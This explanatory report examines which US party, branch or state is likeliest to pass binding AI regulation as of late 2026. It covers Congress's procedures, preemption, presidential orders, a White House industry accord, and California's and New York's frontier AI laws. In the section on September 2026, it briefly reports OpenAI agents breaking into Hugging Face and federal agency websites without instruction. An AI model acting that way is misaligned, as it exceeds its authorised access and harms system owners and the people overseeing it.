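# Which US party or institution is likeliest to pass binding AI regulation, and the debate among AI safety advocates over whom to work with

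## Who can make binding AI rules in the United States

Congress, federal agencies, the president and the states can each make some kinds of rules about how companies build, sell and use AI, and the courts decide which of those rules stand. Much of the debate since 2023 has been about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and the frontier developers that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some researchers and campaigners want legal limits on these companies because of catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that AI contributes to mass casualties or comparable damage, including through loss of human control.

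People who want binding AI rules disagree about which party or institution is most likely to impose them, and therefore about whom to work with. That debate changed when Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the elections of November 3, 2026. They take control in January 2027, but President Donald Trump, a Republican who opposes binding rules on AI developers, can still veto bills.

### What makes a rule binding

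A binding regulation is a rule with legal force: somebody can back it with penalties, a court order or the power to stop a product. A voluntary commitment has no such backing. In July 2023, for example, seven companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic promised the Biden White House that they would have their models tested for security risks before release. No law required this, and a company that quietly dropped the promise risked little beyond bad publicity. (The Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, can pursue companies that deceive the public, and a broken promise might count as deception. That is a thin basis for policing model safety.)

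California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers some of the same ground and is legally binding. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and the state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. The law is not especially strict, because each developer writes its own framework. The European Union's AI Act is also binding, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

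### Routes to legal force

A federal statute is the most powerful instrument because it applies nationwide and can set penalties, create and fund an agency, and override state law. Congress has passed narrow laws that touch on AI but no comprehensive one, and states have begun regulating AI themselves. Schmidt's *Trump’s Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws* describes several major state laws that put new safety and accountability duties on AI developers from January 1, 2026.

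A federal agency can also write rules, but only where a statute gives it the authority. The agency usually publishes a draft, takes public comments and issues a final text, which companies can challenge in court. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. An agency that wants to regulate frontier models today therefore has to stretch laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, such as consumer protection or export control, and a judge may reject its interpretation. The Trump administration's legislative framework asks Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking agency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws*.

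An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can bind private companies only by using a power that the Constitution or a statute already gives the president. The president can issue one quickly because it needs no vote in Congress, but the next president can revoke it with a signature.

State law is the remaining route. A bill passed by the legislature and signed by the governor covers companies that do business in the state. Few frontier developers could afford to lose their customers in California or New York, so a single large state can change how a company behaves everywhere. Governors can also issue executive orders, within limits much like the president's. Wolffe (2026) reported in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* that in early December 2026 California Governor Newsom was planning an order to let state agencies prepare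 new AI rules faster, before the legislature had passed the underlying laws.

### Where a federal bill can die

Most bills fail without anyone voting against them. According to *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), a guide by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, a new bill first goes to a committee. The committee's chair, always a member of the majority party, chooses which bills get attention. The decisive session is the markup, where members vote on amendments and then on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect the bill to win, and a chair who dislikes a bill can choose never to schedule one.

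The majority party's leaders also control the agenda on the House floor. They can bring up a bill under "suspension of the rules", which allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires two-thirds of those voting. Otherwise, the Rules Committee, where the majority party outnumbers the minority nine to four, sets the terms for debate. The bill then needs only a simple majority, so a united majority party can pass nearly anything.

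No Senate rule lets a simple majority end debate on a bill, so opponents can block a final vote by prolonging debate or threatening to, which is called a filibuster. To stop them, at least 16 senators must sign a motion for cloture. The Senate votes on the motion two days of session later, and if three-fifths of the chamber agree, usually 60 senators, it can consider the bill for no more than 30 further hours. The bill then needs only a simple majority to pass. Supporters often need 60 votes just to bring a bill up, and the whole procedure takes days of floor time that leaders would rather use for something else.

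Unanimous consent is a shortcut in which a senator asks the Senate to take up or pass a bill, and it does so if nobody objects. This works for measures with almost no opponents. In 2025 the Senate used it to pass the Take It Down Act, which targets sexual images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones. The House passed the same bill under suspension of the rules by 409 votes to 2, and Trump signed it. Rules on frontier developers have never had that level of agreement.

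Both chambers must pass identical text before a bill goes to the president, who has ten days, excluding Sundays, to sign or veto it. After a veto, the bill becomes law only if two-thirds of each chamber vote to override. Overrides are rare, and the Congressional Research Service concludes that Congress usually has to accommodate the president's position earlier in the process. Congress can put pressure on a reluctant president by attaching a measure to a bill he needs, such as the annual defence authorisation. The Senate's rules make this easier, because amendments there usually do not have to concern the subject of the bill. People who want to weaken regulation can use the same tactic.

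### Who holds power after the November 2026 elections

Republicans control both chambers during the lame-duck session, which runs from the election until the new Congress convenes in January. Any bill that has not become law by then lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

| Office | December 2026 | From January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| President | Donald Trump (Republican) | Donald Trump, whose term runs to January 2029 |
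| Senate | Republican majority, 53–47; leader John Thune | Democratic majority, 56–44; leader Chuck Schumer |
| House of Representatives | Republican majority; Speaker Mike Johnson | Democratic majority, at least 259 of 435 seats; Hakeem Jeffries likely speaker |
| Governor of California | Gavin Newsom (Democrat) | Xavier Becerra (Democrat) |

The Democrats' 56 Senate seats include two independents who caucus with the party. Three House races were still undecided on December 2, according to Skinner (2026), in *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*. Jeffries won his party's nomination for speaker by 251 votes to 11. He needs 218 votes from the whole House to become speaker, according to Rosenberg (2026), in *Jeffries Poised to Make History as Democrats Nominate Him for Speaker*.

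These majorities are large by recent standards, but Democrats still cannot make law alone. Even if every Democrat votes for it, a Senate bill needs four Republicans to reach 60 votes. Overriding a veto with all members voting takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 30 in the House. Democrats do gain control of the agenda. Their committee chairs will decide which AI bills get a markup and can call company executives to testify without the president's approval.

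Some Democrats want to weaken the filibuster. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who challenged Schumer for the leadership, ran partly on changing how it works and lost by 38 votes to 12, as Stanton (2026) reported in *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team*. The change is feasible, because the Senate lowered the threshold for nominations to a simple majority in 2013 and 2017. Tomasky (2026), in *Why Now—Not 2028—Is the Right Time for Dems to Reform the Filibuster*, argues that the right time to do it is when a Democratic Senate faces a Republican president. It would help AI legislation only a little while Trump is in office, because he could veto a bill that Democrats passed without Republican support. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, suggests that the midterms could still bring a federal standard. That standard would need either Trump's signature or enough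 Republican votes to override his veto.

States can pass AI laws without Trump's signature. Democrats increased the number of state legislative chambers they control from 39 to 51 in November, which gives them more places to pass such laws. Whether those laws last depends partly on the federal government.

### Preemption

Preemption occurs when a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which ranks federal law above state law. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a legal primer for Congress, distinguishes two forms. Preemption is express when a statute says which state laws it displaces, and implied when a court infers the displacement from the statute's structure and purpose. A court may infer it when federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves no room for the states, as the Supreme Court has held for nuclear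 safety. It may also do so when a company cannot obey both laws at once, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do.

Implied preemption makes a federal AI statute hard to draft, because the statute could override state laws that its text never mentions. Congress can reduce that risk with a savings clause, which lists the kinds of state law that survive. The Supreme Court has sometimes presumed that Congress does not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over health and safety, but Adkins and colleagues note that the Court has applied this presumption inconsistently.

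Congress makes a political choice about how much state law a preemption clause displaces. A federal floor sets a national minimum but allows stricter state requirements (Duke University, 2022), while a ceiling forbids them. Other clauses preempt state law only on certain subjects or for a limited time. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House proposal of 2026, would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years but leave their laws on the use of AI in place, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group. In this debate, a moratorium is a proposed ban on states enforcing their own AI laws for a period of years, with or without a federal standard.

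Supporters of broad preemption want one set of rules for companies that operate nationally, and they trust expert federal agencies more than fifty state legislatures. Opponents want states to be able to experiment and to answer to their own voters. They add that state courts compensate people whom federal rules fail to protect. The effect of preemption on catastrophic risk depends on what the federal law puts in place of the state rules it removes. A statute that required a little reporting and barred states from requiring more would be binding regulation, but it could still leave frontier developers with fewer legal duties than they have now.

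Preemption also gives the two sides something to trade. Developers want a single national standard, and only Congress can reliably provide it. Each new state law makes them want that standard more and so, in principle, makes them more willing to accept federal duties in exchange. They would have less reason to accept those duties if they could get preemption without them. An attempt to restrict state AI laws has already been made, but the Senate defeated it in July 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

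Trump has also tried to override state AI laws without Congress. An executive order of December 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and in January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to the Washington Legal Foundation. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the task force has to persuade judges that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push to Override State* (2026) calls success "far from certain".

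### The AI safety advocates

AI safety advocates are the people and groups who press for policy mainly to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. They agree more about the danger than about what to do. Some have worked for disclosure, testing and outside checks on developers. Among these, the Secure AI Project and Encode, which began as a youth movement, sponsored the California law of 2025. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, lobbies through a sister organisation, and Americans for Responsible Innovation concentrates on Congress. AVERI works on independent audits of frontier developers, and LawAI supplies legal research.

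Other groups want to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The Future of Life Institute organised a 2025 statement calling for a ban until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and the public supports developing it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants an international agreement to halt its development, and ControlAI and PauseAI campaign for similar prohibitions.

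These camps moved closer together in 2026. In November, Newsom published recommendations for California that included mandatory independent oversight, enforceable safety standards, emergency powers to shut down dangerous models, and a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports the reactions. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, urged Newsom and the legislature to enact the recommendations immediately, and AVERI suggested a special session. Charlie Bullock of LawAI praised the report's focus, and Jay Shooster of Citizen Safe AI said that enacting it could make Newsom one of the most important people in history. The governor's office collected these statements, so they include no critics. Even so, organisations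 that had backed a transparency law a year earlier were now endorsing shutdown powers.

Many other groups want AI laws for different reasons. Common Sense Media campaigns to protect children from harmful chatbots and apps. Labour unions want limits on automation and workplace surveillance. Authors and record companies want payment when developers train models on their material. Residents near proposed data centres object to the noise, water use and effect on electricity bills. These groups sometimes join AI safety advocates, most readily to oppose preemption, which threatens state laws that each of them values.

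Their victories are still poor evidence about frontier regulation. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that voter opposition to data centres helped shape key races in November 2026. A candidate who won on that issue has made promises about land and power bills, and may have no view on whether a government should be able to shut down a dangerous model.

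## Presidential action under Biden and Trump

Joe Biden and Donald Trump have both used executive orders to deal with frontier AI, but they had little legal authority to draw on because Congress had passed no statute that regulates frontier models. In October 2023 Biden used an old defence law to make developers report on their largest models. Trump repealed that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. He has since relied on voluntary testing and promises from the companies.

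### Biden's reporting duty

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Besides dangerous models, it covered privacy, algorithmic discrimination and disruption to jobs, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents. Most of the order gave instructions to federal agencies, but one part put a legal duty on AI companies.

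That part told the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly capable model, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Companies had to disclose their current and planned training runs, who held the model's weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned), and how they protected the weights from theft. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do something dangerous. The order did not require a model to pass any test, and it gave the government no power to delay a release.

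A company cannot easily tell in advance whether a model will pose a serious risk, so the order also set a provisional threshold based on computing power. The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations such as additions). For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second had to report those too. Running at full theoretical speed, a cluster of that size would take about eleven and a half days to reach the main threshold. Outside researchers estimated that training GPT-4, the leading model of the time, had taken about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the duty applied to the next generation of models rather than to those already on the market.

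Computing power is a practical trigger because developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts. However, it is only an indirect measure of what a model can do. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same abilities with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold misses more of the models it was meant to cover. The order therefore allowed the Commerce Department to update the threshold.

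The duty's legal force came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 Korean War statute that lets the president direct industry for national defence. It also lets the government demand information from companies about what they can produce. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be trivial for a frontier developer, but few executives would risk prison. Opponents argued that Congress wrote the Act to secure supplies of military goods, not to supervise software. No developer challenged the duty in court, so no judge decided whether Biden had exceeded his authority under the Act.

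### What agencies carried out before the repeal

In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Act to compel developers of the most powerful systems to report information, including safety test results, to the Commerce Department. In September 2024 the department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly. It had not issued a final version when Biden left office. An agency usually has to repeat the whole rulemaking procedure to undo a final regulation. Trump could end the reporting duty much faster because it rested on an executive order and a proposed rule.

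Separately, the government began testing AI models with developers' voluntary cooperation. The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute, which signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and published the results.

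Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's order, and he revoked it on January 20, 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. (Some people who work on AI policy think the order did lasting harm by teaching Republicans to associate AI safety with the Democrats' wider agenda.)

### Deregulation in 2025

Three days later Trump signed a replacement. It made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy and told officials to find and undo anything done under Biden's order that stood in the way. An AI Action Plan followed on July 23, with more than 100 policy directives for federal agencies, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). Trump issued three orders alongside it. One sped up data centre construction, and another promoted exports of American AI. The third told agencies to buy only language models that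 put accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality first. This condition on models applies only to federal purchases, so a developer can avoid it by not selling to the government. In December 2025 Trump turned to state AI laws with the order described in the previous section.

The Trump administration kept Biden's voluntary testing programme. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre continued to work with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that autumn it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, the action plan combined deregulation with support for evaluations, national security assessments and biosecurity measures. The voluntary programme outlasted the binding duty, which ended when the presidency changed parties. This is only one case,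 but a plausible explanation is that testing gives any administration useful information about what models can do, and the companies had no reason to lobby against a programme they could leave.

### The voluntary framework of June 2026

The administration's interest in testing grew in 2026, mainly because models had become much better at hacking. Anthropic had given only a small group of trusted partners, such as large technology companies and banks, access to its model Mythos, according to Fortune (2026). White House officials drafted an order on such models, but in May Trump put off signing it. He disliked "certain aspects" of the draft and did not want to hold back American companies in their competition with China, according to Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*.

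The main argument was over how long the government could spend with a new model. The May draft would have allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14. The version Trump signed on June 2 allowed up to 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison by the lobbying firm BGR.

Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies develop a classified benchmark of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

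A developer can decline at every step, and the order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The order's binding instructions apply to the government. Homeland Security, for example, had 30 days to issue directives on defending civilian federal networks.

A capability test is better than Biden's threshold in one respect, because it measures what a model can do rather than how much computing was used to train it. But this test is also narrower, since the order concerns cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone design a pathogen might never be covered. And because the benchmark is classified, outsiders cannot check where the government has set the threshold.

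Supporters and critics agreed that Trump had changed course. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before deployment, although the Commerce Department's centre had inherited agreements to do this. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, welcomed it in part but accused the administration of having to "redo something it hastily dismantled in its first year", CyberScoop reported. Warner was right that the administration had returned to supporting federal testing before release, but Trump chose not to revive the legal duty to report that Biden had imposed under the Defense Production Act, though he could have used the same law.

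The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the framework. It did not disclose the document, the measures it would use in testing or the date when companies would start (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The text was still secret on September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). When both the terms and the participants are unknown, nobody outside the government and the companies can tell whether a developer has kept to the arrangement, though there may be good reasons to hide the details of a hacking test.

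### September 2026

By September Trump was under pressure to do more. In July OpenAI's autonomous systems had broken into Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models, and the company later disclosed further incidents. Just before the White House meeting at the end of September, OpenAI revealed that its agents had also accessed the websites of three federal agencies, according to AFP's *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026). Several people at AI companies resigned or issued public warnings. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed.

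Reporters asked Trump about this the next day in Ireland. He accepted that AI needed some regulation but gave no specifics. He blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). In posts that month he called warnings about AI a "hoax" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a smart president.

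If taken seriously, the remark about a smart president is a proposal to rely on one person's judgement instead of rules. A president can react faster than Congress and can weigh secret intelligence that legislators and judges may not see. But no statute plainly allows a president to order a developer to stop training a model because it looks dangerous, so even a well-informed president might have to ask the company to cooperate. The arrangement would also end with the president's term, while developers would still be building models.

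On September 29 Trump hosted a White House lunch for 31 guests, including the heads of most of the leading AI companies. The same day he signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government use, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. He told reporters that the technology is "not artificial". The order does not change what developers may do, and a president cannot change the statutory definitions of artificial intelligence. The new term could still cause confusion, because some AI safety advocates want to ban superintelligence, and federal agencies may now use nearly the same word for ordinary AI tools such as fraud-detection software.

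### The accord of September 29

At the same meeting, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Musk for xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder were at the lunch, but neither company signed.

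Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up if they train and deploy frontier models:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and they should ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
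- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- A committee of independent members of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and sees that problems are fixed.

The design closely resembles how large companies check their financial accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside accounting firm and an audit committee of the board. The model is sensible because each layer can catch mistakes or concealment in the one below. In finance, it also has the force of law. After the Enron and WorldCom frauds, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which made top executives personally certify their companies' accounts, created a federally supervised body to inspect the auditors and set prison terms for false certification.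 The accord has the same layers but none of these legal powers. Each company chooses and pays its auditor, the findings go to its own board, and the four steps do not include a report to the government or the public.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", a phrase with no legal effect. A court enforces a contract when the parties intended to create legal obligations, exchanged something of value and wrote terms clear enough for a judge to identify a breach. The accord sets no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026), and a judge would struggle to decide whether a company's controls were "robust". The Federal Trade Commission might act on a broken promise, as with the 2023 commitments, and a listed company that misled investors about its audits might face a securities case. Both routes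 punish misrepresentation, so a company that announced it was leaving the accord would have little to fear from either.

The accord leaves room for legislation. Its text includes the sentence "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations," as quoted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The table compares the accord with the two earlier measures.

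| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's testing framework, June 2026 | White House accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Mainly those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Those that pass a classified threshold for cyber capability | Frontier models of the six signatories |
| What developers do | Report training plans, security measures and test results | May give the government up to 30 days' early access | Set up controls, internal checks, outside audits and board oversight |
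| Who receives the findings | Commerce Department | National security agencies | The company's own board |
| Penalty for refusing | Fine or prison under the Defense Production Act | None | None |
| Position in early December 2026 | Revoked in January 2025 | Order in force | First deadlines on December 31 |

### The administration's case for self-policing

*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance used the events of September 29 to defend working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

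One argument against such regulation is that American rules bind American developers but not their Chinese rivals. If the rules slowed American companies enough for a Chinese company to take the lead, the United States would face the same dangerous technology with less knowledge of how it worked and fewer ways to defend itself. Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins" and suggested that winning would itself help deal with the risks. House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some guardrails" but warned that losing the lead would threaten national security, as ABC News reported.

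This is a good argument against a long pause or a slow licensing system that applied only to American companies, but it is weaker against the measures in the accord. Six companies have said they can afford internal controls and outside audits. A law requiring the same things would add only a little to the costs of a company that meant to keep its word, since it would need more lawyers and could not change its procedures as freely. The law would mainly affect companies that had not signed or that later changed their minds.

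Another reason is that a president who depends on the AI boom for economic growth will be reluctant to frighten investors with new rules. Spending on data centres and computing equipment has sped up the economy and lifted share prices, which has encouraged richer Americans to spend more, as Rugaber and colleagues note. But legal uncertainty can frighten investors too. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic's stock market listing documents warned that the company might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and that it was unclear which laws applied to harms from chatbots. Clear duties might make some of those risks easier to price.

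The administration also argues that the government already has the powers it needs. Trump told reporters that models were too complex for outsiders to inspect easily, and that when people misused them "we are going to nab them". He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but, as Duball points out, not the Federal Trade Commission. The June order directed the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI for hacking, under existing laws on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud. The argument has some merit, because a ban on breaking into computers stays relevant when the technology changes, while a detailed technical rule can become outdated. Johnson said that technological progress had already made an earlier House task force's AI proposals obsolete, and Biden's computing threshold had a similar weakness.

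But criminal law is a poor fit for the incidents that prompted the accord. The main federal hacking statute punishes people who gain access to a computer intentionally or knowingly. When an AI agent breaks into a system during a test without being told to, prosecutors may have no one to charge. A class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach relies instead on California's computer fraud law. Prosecutions and lawsuits also come after the harm, so they are a weak answer to a catastrophe that kills many people. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, wants liability combined with regulation and with measures to reduce racing between developers.

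A defender of Trump could add that a president has few alternatives, since even Biden, who wanted binding rules, imposed only a reporting requirement. A president's limited authority explains why neither man created a licensing system by order, but not why Trump also opposes legislation that would expand that authority.

### What has happened since the signing

Trump said in September that he was considering a board of about ten people to oversee the accord and would soon name an official to lead AI policy. The administration set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, which adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Clayton ran the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, so he knows the system of financial audits that the accord resembles.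 One vice chair is Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump chose in 2025 to lead the Federal Trade Commission.

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the task force and the six companies met and agreed on some. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies also "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

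So far, the accord has produced a task force, a charter and a set of dates. The dates are an improvement, because a company with no auditor on January 1 will have missed a specific public commitment, but they are easy to meet. OpenAI and Anthropic had outside organisations testing some of their models well before the accord, and Stan notes that there is no deadline for the new auditors to finish their work. A company could hire one in December and meet the deadline without anyone having examined a model.

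The arrangement also depends heavily on Trump. A later president could disband the task force on the first day in office, as Trump revoked Biden's order on his, and Trump could lose interest before then. In less than eighteen months, he has already gone from repealing federal oversight to inviting a limited form of it. The companies might keep their auditors anyway if investors or insurers came to expect them. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. If Congress tries to write the four steps into law, the signatories will have to decide whether they still support them with penalties attached.

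## The California and New York frontier AI laws

State laws already require frontier developers to do part of what the White House accord calls for. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on safety frameworks, disclosure and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Democrats control the governorship and both legislative chambers in all three states, so they could pass these laws without Republican votes and without facing anything like the US Senate's 60-vote threshold. In California and New York, the main obstacle was the governor. Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first frontier bill in 2024, and Kathy Hochul signed New York's in 2025 only after legislators agreed to rewrite it.

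### SB 1047 and the 2024 veto

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's order, at a computing cost of over $100 million. The bill would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training such a model and hire an outside auditor every year. They would also have had to be able to turn off the models they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

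The bill would also have created a duty of care, requiring developers to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. If a violation caused death, injury or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. A developer that published and followed a safety plan could still have breached the duty if a judge later decided that the plan was inadequate.

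The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the Center for AI Safety backed the bill, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Elon Musk also supported it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Eight of California's Democrats in Congress also opposed it and wrote to Newsom that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

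Wiener made concessions in August, removing a planned Frontier Model Division and the penalty for perjury, according to Bustamante. Newsom vetoed the bill anyway on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and said that a state law might be justified if Congress did nothing. But he objected to regulating models by their cost and size. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

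Newsom was right that size is a crude measure of danger, but that is a reason to cover more models, not to exempt the largest ones. A year later he signed a law with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold probably wasn't the main reason for his earlier veto. The new law differed mainly in how much it required of developers.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom brought in outside experts. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach in its final report in June 2025. Companies would design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and the government would check what they said. In July, Senator Scott Wiener's office announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he was expanding SB 53 to put these recommendations into law. Until then, SB 53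 had been a smaller bill centred on whistleblowers.

Legislators then cut the bill back "to address opposition concerns", according to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a September hearing. They removed the independent audits that would have started in 2030, lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections. They also narrowed some categories of reportable incident to events that had caused harm, which became important the following summer. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

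Anthropic supported SB 53, along with unions, civil society groups and AI safety organisations. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, two technology industry groups, still opposed it in September, and the California Chamber of Commerce wanted further changes. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after his veto. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) said the law would "both boost innovation and protect public safety".

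### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Alex Bores, a Democratic state Assembly member who later ran for Congress, wrote the bill. It prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. In one respect this went further than SB 1047, because a developer could have broken the law just by releasing a model that was too dangerous, while most of SB 1047's penalties depended on harm or an imminent threat.

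Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. New York governors often bargain this way because legislators who refuse risk a veto. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that, in her signing memorandum, she criticised the bill for imposing broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendment, which she signed on March 27, 2026, repealed the original text and replaced it. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, much of the new text came from California's law, but several of New York's own provisions remained.

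The table compares the early proposals with the laws. For New York, it uses a draft from before the June vote, published by the New York State Senate. Legislators dropped that draft's whistleblower protections before passing the bill.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | Early RAISE draft (2025) | RAISE Act (as amended 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on dangerous models | Duty of reasonable care | None beyond the company's own framework | Ban on deployment if risk is unreasonable | None beyond the company's own framework |
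| Shutdown capability | Required | Dropped | Not included | Not included |
| Annual outside audit | Required | Dropped | Required | Dropped |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | Yes, for some employees | Yes | Dropped |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### What the two laws require

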